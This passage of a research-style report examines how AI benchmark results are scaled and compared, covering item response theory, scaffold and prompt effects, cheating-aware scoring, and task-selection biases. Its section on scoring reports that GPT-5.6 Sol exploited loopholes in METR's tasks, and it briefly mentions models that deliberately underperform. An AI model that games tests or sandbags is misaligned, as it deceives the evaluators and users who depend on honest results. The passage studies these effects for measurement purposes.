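Leaving out OpenAI also changes the mix of older and newer models. To avoid this problem, Meng and colleagues compared each developer's newer models with its own older ones, which was possible for Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen. The effect was 0.52 logits with all four developers. Without OpenAI, it was 0.19, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.51. The comparison makes it less likely that the mix of developers alone explains the result, but the evidence from developers other than OpenAI remains weak.

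The estimate also depends on which problems serve as anchors. Before the bias correction, it is 0.72 with only easy problems and 0.32 with only medium ones. If newer models have also improved unusually fast on medium problems, treating those problems as free of differential item functioning (DIF) hides part of the effect.

Repeated attempts alone do not explain the newer models' advantage on hard problems. Older models solved 3.8% of these problems per attempt and 7.0% within ten attempts, while newer models solved 27.6% with one. Longer reasoning within an attempt could still explain the advantage. Meng and colleagues do not separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of larger models or more computing time, and they tried many analyses before settling on this one. The result is reasonable evidence of a modest change in difficulty for competitive programming, but it does not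 show that the same change occurred in long tasks.

### Differences between developers

Differences between developers are harder to fit on one scale, because they can reverse the order of systems from one kind of task to another. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, point out that giving each task its own slope does not solve this. In the two-parameter model, the system with the higher capability is more likely to succeed on every task, as long as the slopes are positive. The model therefore can't represent one system that is better at programming and another that is better with images.

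Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialisation in their Rosetta Stone fit. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images. Using one capability number per model still fit the data fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

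Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variance. The next largest, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weights to benchmarks in which models act over many steps and negative weights to vision benchmarks and very hard mathematics. The five models that rank highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

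The dominant component may reflect a single underlying ability that helps with everything. Alternatively, developers may train models separately for many kinds of work, so that unrelated abilities rise together. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for separate abilities. Either way, one number can summarise past progress well. But separate abilities could stop rising together if a developer stopped investing in one of them.

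High correlations between benchmarks do not show that one difficulty scale fits every system, because progress over time can also produce them. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. It warns that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises these correlations. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same year, each with a variance of 1, but both rise together over the years, adding a shared variance of 4 to each. Across all years, their correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

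### What BenchMIRT's dimensions mean

If systems have several abilities, an analyst can estimate more than one capability for each. In multidimensional item response theory with two capabilities:

logit(probability of success) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − d

In a model with two capabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, each task has two slopes, α₁ and α₂, which determine how much each capability matters, and a constant d for difficulty. The second capability can also explain some differential item functioning (DIF). If one developer's systems have more of θ₂, tasks that need θ₂ will appear unusually easy for them in a model with only one capability.

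*BenchMIRT*, a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies this idea to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark should measure, yet it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

Most benchmarks matched their intended purpose, but several did not:

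- BBQ tests for social bias, but its scores depend much more on general reasoning than on safety. A low score may mean that a model misunderstood the questions.
- WMDP asks for dangerous knowledge and rewards models for failing to provide it. Models with stronger reasoning tend to score lower.
- WildJailbreak mixes two kinds of prompt. Success on the harmful prompts goes mainly with safety, while success on the harmless ones, which test for excessive refusal, goes mainly with reasoning.

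A single scale for all 16 benchmarks would be hard to interpret, because better reasoning raises some scores and lowers others. The case for a single scale is stronger for the six reasoning benchmarks, which include MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, because one dimension was enough to describe what they mainly have in common.

But the dimensions depend on the benchmarks Ai2 chose. Ten of the 16 came from a safety suite, so it isn't surprising that safety emerged as a dimension. Ai2 acknowledges that another mix could produce different dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, divides safety into three dimensions. Earlier studies also disagree about how many factors make up general capability. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in language models' results in 2023, while Ilić found one.

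Adding dimensions does not always improve rankings. When Ai2 ranked models by their predicted performance on questions left out of the fit, the plain average score did slightly better than BenchMIRT. The extra dimensions are more useful for explaining which questions a model fails than for deciding which model does better overall.

### When a single scale is good enough

How much these differences matter depends on how far apart the systems are. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five families of models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They estimated how much each question favoured some families over others after allowing for capability (its DIF). They then kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid testing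 the method on the data used to choose the questions, they chose them using models from one set of owners and ranked models from another.

The overall rankings changed little, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families changing order. Reversals were much more common among pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs that reversed | With the same number of random questions |
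|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing questions with high DIF reversed the order of many more close pairs than removing random questions did. On those four, close pairs within the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than when random questions were removed, so differences between families explain only part of the result. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

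A single scale is useful for comparing models that are far apart, such as the best models of 2023 and 2026, on a broad mix of tasks. A half-point lead is a poor basis for claiming that one current model is better than another. The scale is also a poor guide to specialised work. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index score despite being very capable in its domain. A firm that needs a model for reading technical drawings should choose one by its results on similar images, even if another model has a higher overall score.

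Predicting individual answers takes even more dimensions. Before looking for differences between model families, Zheng and Yang chose the number of dimensions that best predicted answers left out of the fit. That number ranged from 8 to 128, depending on the benchmark and the group of models. The dimensions are statistical patterns, not separate abilities, but they show how much information about individual questions an overall score omits.

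A system's pattern of successes can partly reflect the form of the answers instead of ability. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of the same Mistral model on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. One version solved 109 and the other 113, but one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. An analyst who saw only which questions each version solved might mistake these preferences for different abilities.

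### What would settle the matter

To find out whether newer models have improved unusually on hard tasks, evaluators need results on individual tasks from before and after the change, difficulty labels that do not come from AI results, and either the same scaffold for every model or no scaffold at all. They also need older and newer models of equal capability to separate differential item functioning from slope.

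Few public datasets meet these conditions. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis on five mathematics contests from 2025, but each had results from at most two models released before September 2024, and the data didn't include how many people solved each problem. Companies have since withdrawn the leading older models, so evaluators can no longer run them on new tests. Older models with public weights are still available, but these don't include the OpenAI models on which the LiveCodeBench result largely depends. To allow future comparisons, evaluators could test current models many times on a fixed set of tasks before companies withdraw those models.

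Comparisons between developers may include too few models to estimate task difficulties separately for each company. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and avoids separate estimates because it is unclear whether such small groups are sufficient. Several versions of one model add less information than the same number of independently developed models, so releasing more versions will not by itself solve the problem.

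Epoch AI suggests testing whether one ability underlies success on many tasks by using an uncontaminated benchmark of a task that is unusual for language models. If scores on it closely followed general capability among models of similar age, the case for a single scale would be stronger. Choosing the task is difficult because outsiders do not know what developers included in training.

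## Separating the model from its scaffold, prompt and scoring

Most rows of a response matrix record a model running with a particular scaffold, prompt and budget, under a particular scoring rule. If a developer changes some of these along with the model, a better score may come from a more capable model, from those changes or from both.

### Model effects and context effects

Adding a term for the context to the Rasch model makes the problem explicit. For model m, context k and task j:

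logit(probability of success) = θₘ + cₖ − bⱼ

The context effect cₖ is what context k adds to the log-odds of success on every task.

Suppose an old model with an old scaffold solves 40% of a set of equally hard tasks, and a new model with a new scaffold solves 65%. The logit of the success rate rises from −0.41 to 0.62, a gain of 1.02. Difficulty cancels out because both systems attempted the same tasks, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold. The new model could account for all of the gain or none of it, and it could even be worse than the old one if the new scaffold more than makes up for it.

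The developer then runs the old model with the new scaffold, and it solves 52%, which has a logit of 0.08. Only the scaffold differs between the 40% and the 52%, so the scaffold is worth 0.49 logits. Only the model differs between the 52% and the 65%, so the model is worth 0.54. (Without rounding, the two add up to 1.02.)

This division assumes that the new scaffold helps both models equally. The fourth combination, the new model with the old scaffold, tests the assumption. If it holds, that combination should solve about 53% of the tasks. Suppose it solves only 45%:

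| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 0.49 |
| New model | 45% | 65% | 0.82 |
| Gain from the model | 0.20 | 0.54 | |

The scaffold now helps the new model more than the old one, which statisticians call an interaction. The new model is 0.20 logits better with one scaffold and 0.54 better with the other, so no single figure describes the improvement.

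Interactions are hard to detect. With 100 independent results for each combination, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.41 logits, larger than the interaction of 0.33 in the table. The developer would need nearly 600 results per combination to distinguish that interaction from chance.

Variation in difficulty can also look like an interaction. Suppose half the tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. A system with ability 0 solves 50% of them, a system with ability 1 solves 61% and a system with ability 2 solves 74%. The logit of the overall score rises by 0.45 between the first two systems and by 0.60 between the last two, although ability rises by 1 each time. Analysts can avoid this mistake by fitting results on individual tasks instead of overall scores.

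Whether capability belongs to a model or to a model in a context is partly an empirical question. If model and context effects add, the gap between two models is the same in every context, and it makes sense to call one more capable without naming a context. But if model and context interact strongly enough to change which model does better, the comparison holds only for a stated context.

### New models rarely run on old scaffolds

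Few public datasets contain all four combinations, or even three. Meng and colleagues looked for them in METR's results on its longest tasks. When they kept only the results from one scaffold that had run models from both before and after September 2024, just one newer model remained, and it was not a reasoning model. They found a similar problem in SWE-bench.

When new models are tested only on new scaffolds and old models only on old ones, model generation and scaffold generation are *collinear*, meaning that they change together. Testing a hundred more new models on new scaffolds would not separate their effects, because none of the results would show a new model on an old scaffold or an old model on a new one.

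Even on LiveCodeBench, which uses no scaffold, Meng and colleagues had to decide what counts as the model and what counts as its context. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and they count that reasoning as part of the model. If they had treated it as part of the inference budget, they would have attributed some of the newer models' improvement to the context.

### Estimating scaffold ability from leaderboards

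Coding leaderboards offer more variety, because anyone can submit a model with their own scaffold. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies the additive formula to four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a computer terminal) and GSO (making programs run faster). The same combination of model and scaffold seldom appears on two of these leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds recur more often, which makes it possible to fit all four benchmarks together.

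As with linking task sets, the tested combinations must connect all the models and scaffolds, directly or through other models and scaffolds. If a model and a scaffold have only been run with each other, the results determine only the sum of their abilities. If that sum is 3, the model could be at 3 and the scaffold at 0, or both could be at 1.5.

The software still reports a number in such cases, but the split between model and scaffold comes from its starting assumptions. This affects many of the scaffold estimates, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. Ge and colleagues warn that the data cannot determine the values for these scaffolds. Scaffolds that ran once with a strong model tend to have high estimates, which suggests that part of the model's contribution is attributed to the scaffold.

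The model estimates range from −5.0 logits for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much wider spread than among scaffolds. But the ten strongest models are within 1.6 logits of one another, and switching from the scaffold SWE-agent 1.0 to OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 adds about 1.4 logits. Changing the scaffold can therefore matter about as much as choosing among the leading models.

Ge and colleagues tested the additive formula by predicting results for combinations of model and scaffold that they had left out of the fit. The model and scaffold in each combination both appeared elsewhere in the data, but not with each other.

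| Method | AUC on SWE-bench Verified | AUC on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Rasch model fitted to all the results, including those left out | 0.949 | 0.935 |

They also estimated model abilities from only the runs by Terminal-Bench 2.0's creators, who used one scaffold, Terminus 2, for every model. These estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with the abilities from the additive fit to all scaffolds.

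The formula predicts well, but that doesn't firmly establish that interactions between models and scaffolds are small. The average model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ran with only about three scaffolds, including Terminus 2, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the high correlation. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the model's and scaffold's abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower of the two gave 0.937. A difference of 0.002 is weak evidence for choosing among these rules, even though they differ on whether a good scaffold can fully make up for a weak model, which is possible if only the higher ability counts but not if only the lower one does.

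Ge and colleagues caution that the effects may stop adding up as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

Changing the scaffold seems to affect systems' scores more than their order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results on some of a benchmark's tasks to predict results on the whole benchmark. For scaffolds left out of the analysis, the best method ranked 90% of pairs of systems correctly. The predictions explained 65% of the variance in scores, compared with 90% when the analysis could include other systems with the same scaffold. Most of the evidence about unfamiliar scaffolds comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, because the other seven benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.

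### One model on two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

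| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning makes a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Astra does far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, so their better results are not due to a bigger budget.

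Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra's best score on that harness is 62.7%, still far ahead of Sol's, but 37 of the 92 percentage points in the reported gap between the two models come from the switch of harness.

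OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier experiment that comes close to the missing combination of the older model with the newer kind of harness. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, an increase of 1.4 logits.

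Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raises Astra's score at maximum effort by 3.7 logits. With the same gain, Sol would have scored about 87%. Astra therefore seems to benefit more from its developer's features than Sol did, which is an interaction between model and harness. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used its own version of the harness and a different set of games. ARC-AGI-3 scores also measure how efficiently a system plays compared with people, not how often it succeeds, and near 100% a small change in score produces a large change in logits.

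### Prompt wording

Question wording is a smaller part of the context, but it changes in nearly every comparison between benchmarks. Jo and Wilson represent a result as the model's true performance plus separate effects for wording, settings and other context. True performance and the effect of wording can't be separated using results from a single wording, so they rewrote each question many times without changing its meaning. They treat the average result over these versions as true performance, and the gap between the original result and that average as bias.

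Across seven small open models and eight tasks, 38 of 56 comparisons showed a systematic bias, the largest about 15 percentage points. The direction of the bias differed between models, so the original wording could also change their ranking. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two larger OpenAI models from 2025, were less sensitive, but their bias still reached 8 points.

The average over many wordings still depends on which wordings someone chose. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new versions. If these were just less clear than the originals, models would always score higher on the originals. Some open models scored higher on the originals and others scored lower, which counts against that explanation.

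Jo and Wilson calculate a confidence interval for the average with a *clustered bootstrap*:

1. Ask each question in several wordings (20 in their experiments) and average the results for that question.
2. Draw the same number of questions at random, allowing repeats, and average their averages.
3. Repeat this many times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The method resamples whole questions because 20 versions of one question give less information than 20 different questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of 10,000 prompts correctly, and the prompts are 20 versions each of 500 questions. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about one percentage point either side of 60%. But if the model's success rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, the clustered interval is about 3.5 points either side.

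They also propose an adaptive test that selects questions much as the method of Hofmann and colleagues does, but presents each one in all 20 wordings before moving on. It needed between 4% and 27% of the questions to reach standard errors comparable to those from the full set. In practice it may need more questions, because the formula for its standard error treats the 20 answers as independent once ability is known. If a model is unusually good or bad at one question, all 20 answers are affected, and the formula understates the uncertainty.

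### When cheating counts as success

Scoring rules can move an estimate further than most scaffolds do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated on the same kind of scaffold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reports how the estimate changes under other rules:

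| Treatment of detected cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

These figures come from scoring the same runs in different ways, and METR does not consider any of them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, that would represent about 20 months of progress.

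Leaving out attempts in which a system cheated can change which system scores higher. Suppose system A attempts 100 equally hard tasks, honestly solving 50, honestly failing 20 and cheating on 30. System B attempts the same tasks, never cheats and solves 60. If the cheated attempts are left out, A scores 71% (50 of 70) and B scores 60%. If they count as failures, A scores 50%.

| Treatment of cheating | System A | System B |
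|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50% | 60% |
| Leave out | 71% | 60% |
| Count as success | 80% | 60% |

Leaving out the 30 runs assumes that A would have solved the same share of those tasks honestly as it did of the others. If A cheats mostly when it can't find a solution, 71% is too high. For Sol, leaving out its cheating runs also removes data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon.

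Counting every run in which a system cheats as a failure, and then as a success, gives worst-case bounds on how often it would succeed without cheating. As with ungraded tasks, more runs won't narrow the range if the system keeps cheating equally often. The bounds also require testers to catch all the cheating, since an undetected case is treated as an honest success in both counts. Testers could narrow the bounds by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

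METR's usual rule, which counts exploiting a loophole as a failure, suits a firm that needs its work done as instructed, because a program that only fools the tests is useless to it. The resulting time horizon reflects both what the system can do and how often it follows the rules. A security team might want to record the loopholes separately, since finding them can take considerable skill.

### Standard contexts and best efforts

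OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which settings evaluators should use. OpenAI recommends those in its own products. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from step to step, so a harness that deletes this reasoning puts them in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is good if the aim is to predict how well its products will work.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should solve the games through a minimal interface. That is reasonable for a benchmark of general ability, but giving every model the same context is neutral only if model and context effects add, so that the gaps between models are the same in any shared context. If the effects interact, a shared context favours the models whose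 training it resembles.

The alternative is *best-effort elicitation*, in which testers try to measure the best performance obtainable from a model, which is the sense of capability that matters for misuse. But testers may put more effort into the newest models, and gains from better elicitation then look like gains in capability. A model that deliberately underperforms would also lower the result. The developer's own scaffold is not always the best one to use. Ge and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with several other scaffolds than with Anthropic's Claude Code.

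Extra tools also complicate comparisons with people. In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote programs for individual games, such as a maze solver. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this test as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both harnesses, with separate and clearly labelled results. This keeps readers from confusing the two sets of results, but measuring progress also requires testing some models on both harnesses. Whenever evaluators adopt a new scaffold, they can run at least two older models on both the old and the new one. One older model is enough to estimate the scaffold's effect, and a second of different capability may reveal whether that effect depends on the model. For ARC-AGI-3, the most useful addition would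 be Sol's score with ARC Prize's own adapter on the games that Astra played.

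## When users or benchmark builders choose the tasks

People who use an AI system mostly give it tasks they think it can do. When a better version comes out, they try harder tasks, and the success rate can fall even though capability has risen. Benchmark builders also choose questions with current systems in mind, often discarding those that the systems already solve.

### A better version with a lower score

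Suppose a developer logs 1,000 tasks for each of two versions of a system. Users give version 2 more of the hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 720 of 800 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 78% |
| Version 2 | 380 of 400 (95%) | 270 of 600 (45%) | 65% |

Version 2 is better on both kinds of task but scores 13 points lower overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Reweighting the results to the same mix of tasks corrects for this. On version 1's mix, version 2 would solve 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45%, or 85%. On version 2's mix, version 1 would solve only 54%.

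This calculation requires a record of which tasks were hard. If the log contains only the totals, 780 and 650 successes, a very different history fits equally well. Users might have given version 2 the same 800 easy and 200 hard tasks as version 1, and it might have solved 600 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones, which would make it worse than version 1 on both kinds.

Reweighting by a rough label such as "hard" works only if the tasks under that label stay equally difficult across versions. Suppose half of version 2's hard tasks are like version 1's, and version 2 solves 60% of them. The other half are a new, harder type, and it solves 30% of those. Its average on hard tasks is still 45%, but it would solve 60% of version 1's hard tasks. Its success rate on version 1's mix would then be 88%, so the reweighted figure of 85% is too low.

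In the extreme case, the success rate contains no information about capability. Suppose users always pick tasks one logit easier than the level they believe the system has reached. If they judge that level correctly, the Rasch model gives a success rate of 73%, whatever the system's capability. After an update that adds one logit, success rises to 88% until users notice the improvement, then returns to 73% as they move to harder tasks. A fall in success some weeks after a launch is therefore not good evidence that the developer has made the model worse.

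### Replaying logged tasks

The developer can avoid the problem by drawing one sample of logged tasks and running both versions on all of it. Versions 1 and 2 would score about 78% and 85% on a sample from version 1's log, and 54% and 65% on a sample from version 2's log.

Replay identifies the difference in success rate between the two versions on the sampled tasks. If the Rasch model holds, the paired calculation described earlier also gives the gap in capability, using the tasks that only one version solves.

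The sample must not depend on the recorded results. Replaying only the tasks that version 1 failed would exaggerate version 2's improvement. There are 220 of these tasks, 80 easy and 140 hard. If repeated attempts are independent, version 2 would solve about 63% of them, which looks like a huge improvement on version 1's recorded 0%. But version 1 would solve about 52% on a second run, because many of its failures were bad luck.

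Many real tasks are hard to replay. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the system's first answer, so the logged messages may make no sense after a different answer. A task that involved a website or a software project may need a copy of it as it was at the time. The log also omits tasks that people thought were not worth trying, so a sample from version 1's log may contain few of the tasks that became possible with version 2.

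### Randomly assigning requests

Another solution is to send each incoming request to version 1 or version 2 at random. The two groups then have the same mix of difficulty on average, even if nobody can measure difficulty. Unlike replay, this works for live conversations, provided each conversation stays with one version.

Random assignment identifies the difference in the two versions' success rates on the current mix of requests. This difference changes when the mix changes, so it is not a distance on a capability scale. The next table shows the same two versions under different mixes, with each version's success rates on easy and on hard tasks held fixed.

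| Share of hard tasks | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 20% | 78% | 85% | 7 points |
| 60% | 54% | 65% | 11 points |
| 100% | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

Converting the overall scores to logits does not solve this. Version 2 is ahead by 0.75 logits on easy tasks and by 0.65 on hard ones, but when 20% of the tasks are hard, the overall scores differ by only 0.47. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty shrinks the gap, so an analyst who wants to measure how far apart the versions are still needs results by task or by level of difficulty.

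It also matters whether the developer assigns requests or people to versions. If each person keeps one version for a month, those with the better version may start to give it harder tasks, and the two groups' tasks will no longer be comparable. The experiment then measures the combined effect of a better system and more ambitious users. A firm deciding which version to sell may want to know that effect, but it isn't a measure of capability. Assigning each request separately largely avoids the problem if users can't tell which version they have. A user who gets a bad answer may also ask again, which adds another hard request to the log. Counting only the first attempt at each task keeps these retries out of the comparison.

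### Two answers to the same prompt

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Both models receive the same prompt, so neither can gain from easier prompts. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The site can rank answers to open-ended requests that have no clear standard of success.

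The votes show which answers visitors prefer on the prompts they choose to write. Using the same prompt for both models makes the comparison fair, but the size of the gap still depends on what people ask. When a prompt is easy, both answers may be correct and the vote may depend on style. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 70% of votes on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones. If half the prompts are hard, it wins 60% overall, a gap of 0.41 logits. If only a fifth are hard, it wins 54%, a gap of 0.16 logits.

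### What records of use can show

Anthropic's Economic Index reports describe how people use its Claude models, including how complex their tasks are and how often Claude succeeds. These records cover much real work that no benchmark includes. But because users choose the tasks, plotting success against complexity may not give a time horizon comparable to the one METR estimates from test tasks it chooses itself.

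Suppose half of all four-hour tasks suit Claude, and it solves 60% of those and 10% of the others. It would then succeed on 35% of a random sample of four-hour tasks. If users can partly tell the two kinds apart, so that four in five of the tasks they submit are suitable, the recorded success rate is 50%. An analyst would conclude that Claude has a 50% time horizon of four hours, when its horizon on a random sample of tasks would be shorter. The records can also understate Claude's horizon if people do the straightforward tasks themselves and ask Claude only when they are stuck. They are a good guide to how often Claude succeeds at what people currently ask of it, but a poor guide to its limits unless analysts also test some tasks that people did not submit.

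Success in use also depends on the user. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised the workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points. But the workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight a perfectly rational worker would have, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the workers who used it.

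Kong and colleagues estimate that better-calibrated trust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The workers' results therefore understate the difference between the two models. In Kong and colleagues' theory, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate when it relies on much the same evidence as the person, and the person mistakes its agreement for independent confirmation.

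METR's experiment on how AI affects developers' speed shows that selection can also affect a randomised study. Developers propose tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one. In 2026 METR reported that developers were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the tasks they submit, but those tasks no longer represent their work as a whole.

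Suppose AI reduces the time a developer needs by 60% on half of their tasks and by 10% on the other half, an average of 35%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the 60% saving from the experiment, the average saving on the remaining tasks is about 27%. As AI improves and developers become less willing to work without it, they may withhold more tasks, and the experiment could miss much of the improvement.

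METR was measuring uplift, which is how much AI helps people, so the size of any bias in its experiment does not show how often an AI system succeeds on its own. But when measuring capability, too, random assignment protects a comparison only for the tasks that enter the experiment. For example, a company that randomly assigns requests between two versions of an AI system learns nothing about requests that its users never make.

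### Questions that current models failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its builders wanted questions that existing systems could not answer, so they used models to screen every submission. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each question, and two more OpenAI models attempted those without images. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong for it to pass, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers.

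Phan and colleagues say that the scores are low partly by design, because of the screening, and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The four models used to screen every question later scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. They scored above zero partly because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt after getting it wrong on the first, as version 1 would when rerun on its own failures.

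Screening can also distort comparisons between models. For example, models A and B might each have a 90% chance of solving 500 of 1,000 candidate questions and a 10% chance of solving the other 500, with no relation between the questions A is good at and those B is good at. Both would score 50% on the full set. Suppose the builder keeps only the questions that A fails on one attempt, which would be about 50 that A usually solves and 450 that it usually fails. When both models take the finished benchmark, A would score 18% and B would still score 50%.

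Real models differ less than this, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for others. Four models that were not among the screeners scored between 3.0% and 13.4% on HLE. The lowest, Grok 2, scored below three of the screeners, so capability clearly mattered as well. But o3-mini had the highest score, and some of its advantage may come from the fact that it was not used to choose the questions.

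HLE's table of scores leaves out the attempts that decided which questions entered the benchmark, whereas the data from an adaptive test include the earlier answers used to choose later questions. An analyst who had the HLE attempts, including those on rejected questions, could model the selection. A simpler approach is to treat the screening models' scores as too low and compare only models that had no part in the screening. Even then, newer models from the same developers may share the screening models' weaknesses.

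### Faulty questions that pass the screen

Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions, because a model can match a wrong reference answer only by luck or by making the same mistake. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and a model solves 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. The screen keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Human review should remove some of them, but HLE's reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later paid the public to report errors and had students audit a sample.

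Many errors seem to remain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE physics questions had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 physics questions without images, and physicists examined the 98 that it never answered acceptably. The physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, four to the grading and eight to the model. Ansari and colleagues found many more errors partly because they also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions.

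Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the 86 faulty questions were removed. The physicists checked only questions that Sol had failed, so this correction introduces a new selection effect. If Sol had scored zero on all 86, removing them would have raised its score to about 82%, so the removal can account for the whole increase. Sol had already answered 104 of the remaining 116 questions acceptably at least once. Nobody checked those 104, and some could also be faulty, with Sol matching a wrong reference answer.

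Ansari and colleagues point out that Sol had often solved the removed questions and lost the point because the reference answer was wrong. Removing those questions was reasonable. But the corrected set still favours Sol over other models, because the physicists chose which questions to check based on Sol's failures and not the other models'. Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from about 0.3 points to 3.0, although with 116 questions that change could easily be chance.

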